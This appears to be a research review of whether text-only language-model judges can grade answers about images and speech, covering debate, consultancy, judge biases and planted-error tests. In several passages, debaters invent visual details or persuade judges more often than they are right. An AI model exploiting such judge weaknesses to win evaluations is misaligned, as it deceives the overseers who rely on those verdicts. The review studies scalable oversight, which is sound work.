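The labelled items also have to resemble the ones the judge will face. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models, which score answers about images during training, learned shortcuts that depended only on the text. These shortcuts worked well on data like the models' training data and poorly on other data. Likewise, a judge calibrated on ordinary photographs of clocks might look reliable because most of the clocks show the expected time, but fail on clocks that don't. The labelled set therefore needs enough items where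 the expected answer is wrong. Each new version of the judge or of either candidate model also requires new measurements.

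## Giving the judge descriptions and arguments

A text-only judge has more information when each candidate model also describes the input and argues for its answer. Suppose the model that read the water meter as 746.15 describes the third digit as a plain oval. A plain oval is a 0, not a 6, so the description contradicts the reading. The judge now has a reason to prefer 740.15 that it didn't have when it saw only the two numbers.

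The judge can check whether a model contradicts itself (consistency), whether the details it mentions bear on the question (relevance), and whether they would establish the answer if they were true (sufficiency). It can't check whether they are true. If the model instead describes a closed loop with a stroke curving up from it, which fits a 6, its argument for 746.15 passes all three checks. If the other model describes a plain oval, its argument passes too, and the judge again has to guess.

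The value of a consistency check depends on how often wrong models contradict themselves. Suppose the model with the wrong answer contradicts itself in 20% of disagreements and the model with the right answer does so in 5%, independently. Then only the wrong model contradicts itself in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of cases, and only the right one in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%. A judge that rejects the contradictory account when there is only one, and picks at random in the other 77% of cases, is right 19% + 38.5% = 57.5% of the time. Better candidate models would probably contradict themselves less often, which would bring the judge's accuracy closer to 50%.

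### Debate and consultancy

Researchers first studied such arguments as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 54% after consultancy, compared with 48% when they had only the question and the two answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to nine tasks. Debate again helped judges that lacked the source text, though giving them the text helped more. When judges had the same information as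 the debaters, as on MMMU, where they also saw the images, debate brought little or no gain over answering directly.

The debaters in these experiments could quote the story, and a program marked each quote as verified if its words matched the text. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less accurate with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotes, and most accurate with the quotes alone. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from evidence that the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with such evidence, because otherwise a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right.

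A debater can't quote a photograph to a text-only judge in the same way. The closest equivalent is an early experiment with handwritten digits in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Debaters competed to convince a judge, an image classifier that received only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Unlike this classifier, a language model without vision can't use pixels directly and needs someone to describe them in words.

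*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a study of scam videos, describes a debate in which a program checks every citation before the verdict. The judge then checks the debaters' visual claims against the video itself, so the method still needs a judge that can see the video. A text-only judge could use a separate tool, such as a text recogniser, to confirm a detail, but its verdict would then depend on the tool's perception.

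### Four vision-language models before a text-only judge

The fullest test of a text-only judge given descriptions and arguments is in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025). The four candidate models, Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, each had about seven billion parameters. The questions were yes/no questions about pictures from MME, and multiple-choice questions from MMMU (college-level questions) and MathVista (mathematics with diagrams and charts).

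For every pair of models, Adhikari and Lapata kept the questions that the two answered differently, about 8,700 disagreements in all. Each model defended its own answer, whereas Khan and colleagues had assigned answers to the debaters. In the first round, each model listed what it observed in the image and argued from that. In the second, it replied to its opponent. The judge, a language model with 32 billion parameters, received the question, both rounds and a general description of the image from each debater.

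The prompt told the judge to list the debaters' observations and rate each from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability (whether the observation makes sense) and credibility. The judge then kept only those with the top rating on all three, compared them with the same debater's description, and gave its verdict. On multiple-choice questions it could also choose an option that neither debater had defended.

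One published verdict shows both the use and the limits of this procedure. The question was whether a picture had fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. The debater arguing for "yes" counted two grey cars and one minivan, which supports "no". The judge marked this debater down because its description mentioned only clouds and sky, and chose "no" without objecting to the arithmetic.

In another debate, the two Molmo models disagreed over a map that used shades of colour to show hospital beds in US states. In the first round, one said Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and the other said the reverse. In the second round, they swapped claims. A judge checking for consistency would find both debaters inconsistent, and the transcript contains no other evidence about the map.

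The credibility rating is also risky. The prompt told the judge to treat highly detailed observations as credible. Zou and colleagues found that judges already prefer the more informative answer whether or not it is correct, and this instruction may strengthen that preference. A debater can invent details without penalty unless they conflict with something else in the transcript.

### How much the debates improved accuracy

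The table gives percentage accuracy on the disagreement sets. Each row averages over all disagreements involving the named model. The columns show how often the model was right, how often the judge was right with this model as its only adviser, and how often the judge was right after this model debated another.

| Candidate model | Alone | One adviser (consultancy) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
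| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |

The figure for Molmo-O rose from 30.7% to 59.3% with debate, but Molmo-O was the weaker model in every pair, so always taking its opponent's answer would also have raised the figure. A fair comparison is with always trusting the stronger model. Qwen2.5-VL was stronger in all its pairs, so its row gives this comparison. Always trusting Qwen was right 55.0% of the time, and debate was right 60.5% of the time, a gain of 5.5 points.

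For the other pairs, the same comparison follows from the models' overall scores. Two models score the same on the questions where they agree, so the whole difference between their overall accuracies comes from the disagreement set. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the overall accuracies, *N* the number of questions and *D* the number of disagreements. Then

share of disagreements model 1 gets right − share model 2 gets right = (*A*₁ − *A*₂) × *N* / *D*

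Together with the averages in the table, this means that always trusting the stronger model scores 52% or 53% across all pairs and benchmarks, depending on the weighting. Debate scored about 59%, so the judge added six or seven points. It did this without being told which model was stronger, which the simple rule requires knowing.

Some pairs of models lost accuracy, which the average doesn't show. On MME, Qwen scored 82.9% and Molmo-O 70.1%, so Qwen answered about 304 more of the 2,374 questions correctly. They disagreed on 670 questions, and since the answer is always yes or no, exactly one of them was right each time. Qwen was therefore right on about 487 of the 670, or 73%. Adhikari and Lapata report that both consultancy and debate lowered accuracy for very unequal pairs, citing this pair on MME as an example. Using Qwen's answers alone would have been more accurate and taken less computation.

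Debate also added little to advice from the best model. When Qwen was the judge's only adviser, the judge was right 59.9% of the time, 0.6 points less than after debates. With Molmo-O as the only adviser, it was right only 46.5% of the time, so debate mainly protects the judge from a bad adviser. Judges in consultancy tend to trust their adviser too much. Three of the four models persuaded the judge more often than they were right, and Kenton and colleagues found their judges equally convinced by consultants that had chosen the right answer and those that had chosen the wrong one.

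### What the judge may have known already

Some of the improvement probably came from the judge's own knowledge rather than from the debates. Adhikari and Lapata found that the judge added significant value on MMMU, where all four candidate models scored below 50%. But a language model can often answer MMMU questions without the image. One of their sample questions is how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A model that can recall the formula, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the oxygen runs out after four molecules. The judge was more than four times the size of the debaters and had been trained to reason at length, so it could solve some of these questions even if both debaters were wrong.

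Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues measured how well their judges did with only the question and the possible answers. Adhikari and Lapata don't report this for their judge, so we can't tell how much of the six or seven points came from the descriptions and arguments. A useful test would give the same judge only the question and the possible answers, then add the descriptions, and then the full debate.

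### The judge's relatives

The judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen language model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by its own reasoning model, R1. Among the debaters, Qwen2.5-VL also has a Qwen backbone, and so do LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo-D, according to the list of backbones in the earlier study of 12 captioning models. Molmo-O appears to be the exception, with a backbone from the OLMo family.

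The judge was related to every debater except Molmo-O, which complicates the results because language-model judges often favour related models. Whenever Molmo-O debated one of the other three, the judge's relative was also the better model, so a preference for familiar text would have made the judge more accurate. Its accuracy in these debates therefore does not show whether it followed the better argument or the more familiar wording. In the remaining three pairs, both debaters were related to the judge, so a family preference matters less, but the debaters and the judge may well have the same language prior and make the same mistakes.

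Across the debates, a model's share of wins rose roughly in line with its accuracy, which is some evidence that the judge did not strongly prefer one model. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, winning less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate.

A judge from another model family could settle much of this by reading the same transcripts and giving one verdict per debate. Adhikari and Lapata tested neither such a judge nor one that could see the images. Without a judge that could see the images, their experiment shows that a text-only judge can improve on its candidate models, but not that withholding the image helped. No later study appears to have made either comparison on these debates.

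### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata also turned the verdicts into training data. They instructed the judge model to rewrite each verdict as an explanation of the right answer, as if it could see the image. They then fine-tuned four vision-language models on explanations from two of the benchmarks and tested them on the third. Two of these models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in the debates. The table gives accuracy across all three benchmarks, in per cent.

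| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy | Trained on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.0 | 50.4 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 67.4 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.1 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 |

Training on debates raised every model's overall score by 4.2 to 7.8 points, even though about 40% of the verdicts in the training data were wrong. However, Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista fell from 56.7% to 53.0%.

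It is less clear that the judging caused the improvement. Only LLaVA-1.5 did far better with explanations from debate than with those from consultancy. For the other three models, consultancy explanations worked nearly as well, even though they came from less accurate verdicts. These three may have gained mostly from practising written reasoning with text from a much larger model. A good control would have been explanations that the same 32-billion-parameter model wrote without any debate.

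The explanations also contain visual details written by a model that has not seen the image. One explanation answers a question about two umbrellas on a boat and adds that the black umbrella partly hides the blue one. If such a detail is wrong, training on it teaches a model to report things that are not in the picture. The accuracy figures cover only final answers, so they would not reflect this problem.

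### When arguments help a judge

Later experiments help explain when a judge benefits from debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models propose solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic's response to the proposer's improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

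The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But if the rule holds, a text-only judge is poorly placed to benefit from a critic. A critic that sees the photograph can easily be better than the judge at spotting misreadings, but the judge cannot check what the critic reports about the digits, only its claims about logic, arithmetic or general knowledge.

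Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. A single independent critique of each answer may therefore help a text-only judge as much as a longer debate.

Arguments also have to overcome what the judge already believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' opinions on little-known scientific and technological developments before and after a debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among language-model judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. These debates contained no images, but the results give little assurance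 that a text-only judge expecting a clock to show 10:10 would change its judgment when a debater correctly reports 2:50.

Debates about images can also turn right answers wrong. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, compared a single model's answers with the results of a debate on three sets of visual questions, using a judge that also received the image. The debates corrected 4.9% to 9.2% of all answers and turned 3.4% to 5.7% from right to wrong, or about six or seven for every ten they corrected. They used roughly four times as many tokens as the single model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that an adversarial form of debate did poorly on image tasks, while a form that combined several perspectives was among the best.

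*WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) gives text-only models a different role. Vision-language models propose solutions to visual puzzles, and reviewers, which may be text-only, mark each solution as correct, incorrect or uncertain and explain why. A coordinating model turns these comments into questions for the solvers, which look at the image again and revise their answers. If a text-only reviewer of the two meter readings wrote that the correct answer depended on the third digit, the candidate models could check that digit again.

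WISE chooses its final answer by weighted votes over all the rounds. Cherian and colleagues estimate how reliable each solver and reviewer is from the pattern of their responses, without knowing the right answers. This estimate assumes that the models err independently, so an error they share would count as agreement. They report gains of 2% to 7% over earlier debate methods, but these gains are for the complete system and don't show how much the reviewers that could not see the image contributed.

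## Text-only and perceiving judges compared

Adhikari and Lapata's debates did not show whether a judge with the image would have done better. Testing this requires running the same judge on the same items with and without the image. Several groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Removing the image hardly affects the judge's performance in some tests but reduces it to chance in others.

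Much of the conflict comes from how tests define a right verdict. Some count a verdict as right if people preferred the same answer, and others only if the chosen answer is correct. People may prefer an answer because it is fuller or better explained, which a judge can see from the text alone. But a judge needs the photograph to check whether an answer gives the correct reading of a water meter.

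### A description in place of the image

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that later studies still use. Six vision-language models answered questions about photographs, charts, diagrams and other images. Six of the researchers rated and compared the answers, and a judge's verdict counted as right if it agreed with theirs. In most of the tests, the judge saw the image. On a sample of about a tenth of the items, the image was either removed or replaced with a detailed description by GPT-4V.

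The table gives accuracy on pairs of answers, leaving out ties, and the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores for single answers.

| Judge | Pairs, no image (%) | Pairs, description (%) | Scores, no image | Scores, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 53.7 | 55.0 | 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.1 | 54.3 | 0.151 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 59.1 | 0.223 | 0.154 |
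| Gemini | 75.8 | 78.5 | 0.108 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4V | 86.8 | 87.8 | 0.299 | 0.435 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that image descriptions make language models much better judges, but their figures support this only for GPT-4V's scores. The three text-only models gave scores that agreed less with people's when they had a description, and Mixtral lost 19 points on pairwise comparisons. These are old models and may have handled long descriptions poorly.

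GPT-4V's score of 86.8% without the image and its score of 77.3% with the image on the full benchmark cover different items, so they don't show that it judged better without the image. GPT-4V also returned verdicts for only 355 of the 425 pairs when it had no image, but for all 425 when it had a description. The 70 missing pairs may well have been ones it could not decide without seeing the image.

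GPT-4V was also one of the six models that answered the questions. If it misread a chart when answering, it could easily have made the same mistake when describing the chart, and the judge would then have taken the description as confirmation of the answer.

### Why removing the image can cost so little

Zou and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They ran six vision-language models as judges on the same benchmark, after correcting errors in its human labels, and on VL-RewardBench, a deliberately difficult set. Each judge compared pairs of answers with and without the image. They again scored the judges against human preferences.

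| Judge | First benchmark, with image (%) | Without (%) | VL-RewardBench, with image (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 64.9 | 56.3 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |

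The image never added more than about four points, and two judges did slightly better without it on the first benchmark. Zou and colleagues describe the judges as nearly blind to images.

This result is partly due to the benchmark, though. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of its pairs, so a judge that always picked the more informative answer would score about 68%, and it could do so from the text alone. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested with the image and an ordinary prompt did better than this rule. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. Because a judge can score this well just by preferring more informative answers, the benchmark is a weak measure of how much perception helps.

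GPT-4o's overall score also hides two very different results. With the image, it was right on 85.3% of the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer, and on 26.3% of the rest:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% ≈ 66.4%

On the second kind of pair, GPT-4o did much worse than chance. The image also helped most on these pairs, for every judge and on both benchmarks. So the judges made some use of the image when it contradicted the fuller answer, but it seldom changed their verdict.

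### Correcting the candidates before comparing them

A judge may be able to tell from the image that an answer is wrong and choose it anyway, as in the earlier example of the invented park name. In one of two remedies that Zou and colleagues tried, the judge answers the question itself and then compares both candidates with its own answer. This makes the judge's own prediction the explicit standard, which is the problem text-only judges are meant to avoid.

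The other remedy, BIRCH, starts with the judge checking each candidate against the image. The judge corrects what is false and removes what the image does not support. If a candidate mentions a "Boeing 747" and the model of aircraft can't be identified, the judge changes this to a commercial airliner. It then merges the corrected answers into a single text, called the anchor, and compares the original candidates with it. The table shows how both remedies affected GPT-4o on the first benchmark.

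| Method | All pairs (%) | More informative answer preferred (%) | Less informative answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| Own answer as standard | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |

GPT-4o became stricter when it used its own answer. It caught more false details but also rejected true ones that its answer omitted, such as the correct position of a sign. GPT-4o lost 1.3 points overall, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 1.5 points each. Telling a judge to follow its own prediction therefore had little effect here.

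BIRCH avoids the problem because the anchor covers everything that the candidates mention. It raised the accuracy of all eight judges on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points, and models with better vision gained more. It requires a second pass, which increased one judge's time per item from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. GPT-4o still judged fewer than half of the pairs correctly when the less informative answer was the better one, and Zou and colleagues found cases where the judge picked the wrong answer even though the anchor was accurate.

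The anchor is plain text, so a text-only judge could make the final comparison. Zou and colleagues did not try this and had the same model write the anchor and compare the answers. Using a text-only judge would separate reading the image from comparing the answers, although the verdict would then depend on the model that wrote the anchor.

### Questions that the text settles

In some judging tasks, the verdict rarely depends on the image. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images from the life sciences, uses a text-only judge to grade answers against a reference. If the judge reports that it can't tell whether the two agree, the same model tries again with the image. This happened in well under 1% of cases. Typically, the reference named a sample while the candidate gave its lane number, so the judge needed the image to match the lane to the sample.

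Translation is a less obvious case. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge that worked from the text alone with one that also saw the comic. Both flagged translation errors, and human raters assessed each judge's full set of flags for a page. They gave 240 ratings to each judge:

| Rating of the flags | Text-only judge (%) | Judge with the image (%) |
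|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70.0 | 71.7 |
| Partially valid | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Invalid | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Unclear | 4.6 | 11.7 |

The judges performed about equally well, although the raters considered the image helpful or essential in 51.7% of cases. In 57.1% of cases, the raters could see no effect of the image on what the judge had flagged. Drawings can show who is speaking or what "it" refers to, so a judge that made more use of them might have done better. The ratings apply to whole pages, so they don't show which judge was better at finding any particular error.

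An image can make a judge's answers worse when the text contains everything the judge needs. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, gave 13 vision-language models 200 sentences containing phrases like "kicked the bucket", which can be figurative or literal. Each model had to choose one of four labels for how the phrase was used. It did this with no image, with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and with an image of the other meaning. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any image.

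Adding a matching image, which showed the right meaning, changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading image, which showed the wrong one, changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the image changed 11.6%. Of the labels that differed between the two images, only 37% moved toward what the misleading image showed. Agreement with human annotators was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading image.

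The image therefore changed which items the models got right, but not how many. Withholding an irrelevant image would make a judge's verdicts more consistent, which matters if someone relies on single verdicts, but this experiment gives no reason to expect the verdicts to be more accurate. The models were labelling sentences, so the effect on a choice between two answers could be larger or smaller.

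A text-only judge can assess an answer about an image if it has a reliable description of the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models not to answer when the image was blank or showed something else. A judge that read a caption of whatever image the model had received measured how often the models still answered as if they had the right one. Training lowered this rate from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 trained versions of ten models. A judge without captions found the same improvement, but it wrongly counted many responses in which the model had pointed out that something was wrong with the image. The judge without captions was therefore good enough for comparing models, but the caption mattered for judging a single response.

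### Questions that only the input settles

The contrast is much sharper when nothing in the text can settle the question, and the extreme case is when the candidates are themselves images. *VisionQ* (2026) asks judges which computer-vision method produced the best output by a given criterion, such as the form of an object, and counts a verdict as right if it matches the experts' choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69%, where guessing would give 32%. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank tiles or with pictures from another question, all six judges scored between 26.9% and 33.0%. Only two of them ever declined to answer, on at most 8.7% of the questions.

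*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a judge accepts or rejects a single answer, sometimes accompanied by an explanation. Replacing the image with a blank one made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation type. Together with the small differences Zou and colleagues found, this suggests that the image nearly always gives the judge some useful information, and that preference benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting it.

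A judge can struggle to use the deciding information even when the text contains all of it. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), models write programs that build three-dimensional objects, and people vote on which of two objects is better. Where both the judge and the human voter named a winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the vote 77.1% of the time when it saw pictures of the objects and 67.7% of the time when it read only the code. In principle, the code contains everything about how the object looks, but a judge reading it has to work out the shape of a chair from a list of operations, whereas a picture shows directly that one leg is too short. Candidates' descriptions of a photograph are much easier to read than code, but they leave out far more information.

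### Judges that miss what they could see

A perceiving judge's advantage depends on its using the input. One test is to alter the image and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge appears to be ignoring the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) shows that this test can mislead. It compares the test with a second one, which leaves the image unchanged, plants a visual error in an answer, and checks whether the judge detects the error. A judge that ignored the image would be right half the time, and five judges did score close to half when they ran without images.

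When given the image, judges scored above one half in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, so most of them were reading it. In six combinations, an auditor relying only on the alteration test would have dismissed a judge that could detect planted errors. But the same study found that the typical judge reacted to only 54% of the edits to details it could otherwise read, so these judges shouldn't be trusted to notice a changed digit.

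Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, looked for the same weakness inside vision-language models. They sorted the internal representations of words and image patches into 256 groups each, then replaced every representation with the average of its group, which removes fine detail. On six visual tasks, such as counting objects or telling which of two points is nearer, doing this to the text after the image lowered the accuracy of seven models by an average of 25.9 points. Doing it to the image lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the text includes the question and the answer options, which are needed to answer. They also made the replacements at different depths in the network. The small loss for the image is still surprising, because the tasks were chosen to depend on looking closely.

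The largest set of planted errors comes from Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions about images and then write altered versions of its answers, for example by changing a red car to a blue one or moving a book from under a table to on top of it. Human reviewers checked that each alteration was a real error. Four frontier models then judged the answers with access to the images.

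When the judges compared an original answer with its altered version, they failed to prefer the original in 11.6% to 22.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt. When they scored one answer at a time, they gave both versions the same score in 24.6% to 47.6% of cases. Giving them the original answer as a reference reduced this to between 15.1% and 21.8%. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend comparison over scoring. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it generally made the judges worse at comparisons.

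A control in the same study casts doubt on how many errors the judges detected when comparing answers. Reviewers had separated out harmless alterations, such as paraphrases, for which a good judge should rate the two answers equal. The judges still preferred the original in 77.5% to 88.0% of these cases. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original over a wrong version 88.4% of the time and over a harmless version 87.3% of the time.

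Khan and colleagues take this to mean that judges pick a winner even when both answers are equally good. That would explain why the judges picked a winner, but not why they so consistently picked the original. Some of the "harmless" versions may have been slightly worse in ways the reviewers thought too small to penalise. The original answers may also read more naturally than edited ones, and Gemini had written them itself. In either case, a judge could have preferred many of the originals without checking the image.

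The study did not include text-only judges, which would be the obvious next test. If a judge without the image also preferred the original in, say, 75% of the comparisons, most of the success in those comparisons would come from the wording. For alterations that leave both versions equally plausible and fluent, such as red to blue, a text-only judge should score about 50%, and a perceiving judge's advantage over that would be due to the image.

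### Reading speech and hearing it

A transcript leaves out tone, emphasis, pace, hesitation, the speaker's voice and background noise. Whether this matters depends on what the judge is asked. A judge can use transcripts to decide which of two spoken replies gives the right opening hours, but not which better comforts an upset caller if one reply sounds bored. Hearing the recording doesn't guarantee understanding it, though. The voice-assistant scenarios described earlier also depended on delivery, and even the best system with access to the audio failed most of them.

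A text-only judge can take into account notes in a transcript, such as "sighs" or "long pause", but a person or a model must first listen and decide what to note. These notes have the same limits as a candidate model's description of a photograph. If nobody notes the tone of a sarcastic remark, it will look sincere to the judge.

Hearing the recording also gives the judge more ways to err. If one reply is in a clear, warm voice and the other is in a flat voice with some hiss, a listening judge may choose the reply that sounds better over the one with better content, much as judges that see images prefer the fuller answer. One could test for this by recording the two replies in different voices, then swapping the voices and having the judge compare the replies again. A judge that evaluates only content should choose the same reply both times.

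People may not agree on the standard for judging speech, which makes it hard to say which kind of judge is right. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected ratings of the same responses from people who read them and people who heard them. The readers' and listeners' favourites coincided for only 53 of 100 prompts, not significantly more than the 50 expected by chance (*p* = 0.31). Taken at face value, this means that transcripts can't stand in for speech at all, since even a judge that perfectly predicted the readers' choices would predict the listeners' choices little better than chance.

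The study's own check suggests that ordinary disagreement among raters could explain the low agreement between readers and listeners. On a smaller set of prompts, the researchers randomly split each group of raters into two halves and compared the halves' favourite responses. The two halves agreed 54.3% of the time on average for readers and 56.4% for listeners, which is about as low as the agreement between readers and listeners.

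Ratings from half a group are noisier than ratings from the whole group, and the uncertainty is wide (43% to 67% for the readers), so hearing the responses may still have changed some preferences. But most of the disagreement could be noise. When two responses are this close, neither a text-only judge nor a listening judge can be expected to match the raters, so a low score is weak evidence about either judge's ability. A fair comparison needs pairs on which listeners agree with each other, or questions with a known answer.

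### When the input improves the verdict

How much a judge gains from the image or recording depends on how good its choice would have been without it. Let *t* be the judge's accuracy from the text alone. Let *s* be the share of disagreements in which it perceives the deciding fact correctly and acts on it, and *e* the share in which it misperceives that fact and chooses wrongly as a result. If it falls back on the text in the remaining cases, and is right in a share *t* of them, its accuracy with the input is

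*s* + (1 − *s* − *e*)*t*

and the gain over judging from the text alone is

*s*(1 − *t*) − *et*

Take a judge that acts on a correct perception in 50% of disagreements and is misled by a wrong one in 10%. The value of the input then changes a great deal with the kind of question:

| What the text tells the judge | Accuracy from text alone (%) | Accuracy with the input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost everything | 90 | 86 |
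| Nothing | 50 | 70 |
| Mostly the wrong thing | 20 | 58 |

When the text is nearly enough to grade an answer, as in grading against a reference, a judge that also sees the image would have to perceive it correctly nine times as often as it misperceives it to match a text-only judge. Adding the image therefore risks new errors and can improve the grading only slightly. In the water meter case, the text gives no help, so even a judge that is mediocre at reading dials will usually do better than one that guesses.

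The last row covers disagreements where the wrong answer is the expected one or the more informative one. The image or audio helps most here, but a judge that uses it less will still do badly. If a judge's accuracy from the text is 20%, and it acts on a correct perception in 20% of these disagreements and is misled in 10%, it is right 34% of the time. GPT-4o scored even lower, 26.3%, on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Even with no misperceptions, a judge with 20% accuracy from the text has to see and act on the deciding fact in 37.5% of these disagreements to match a coin toss.
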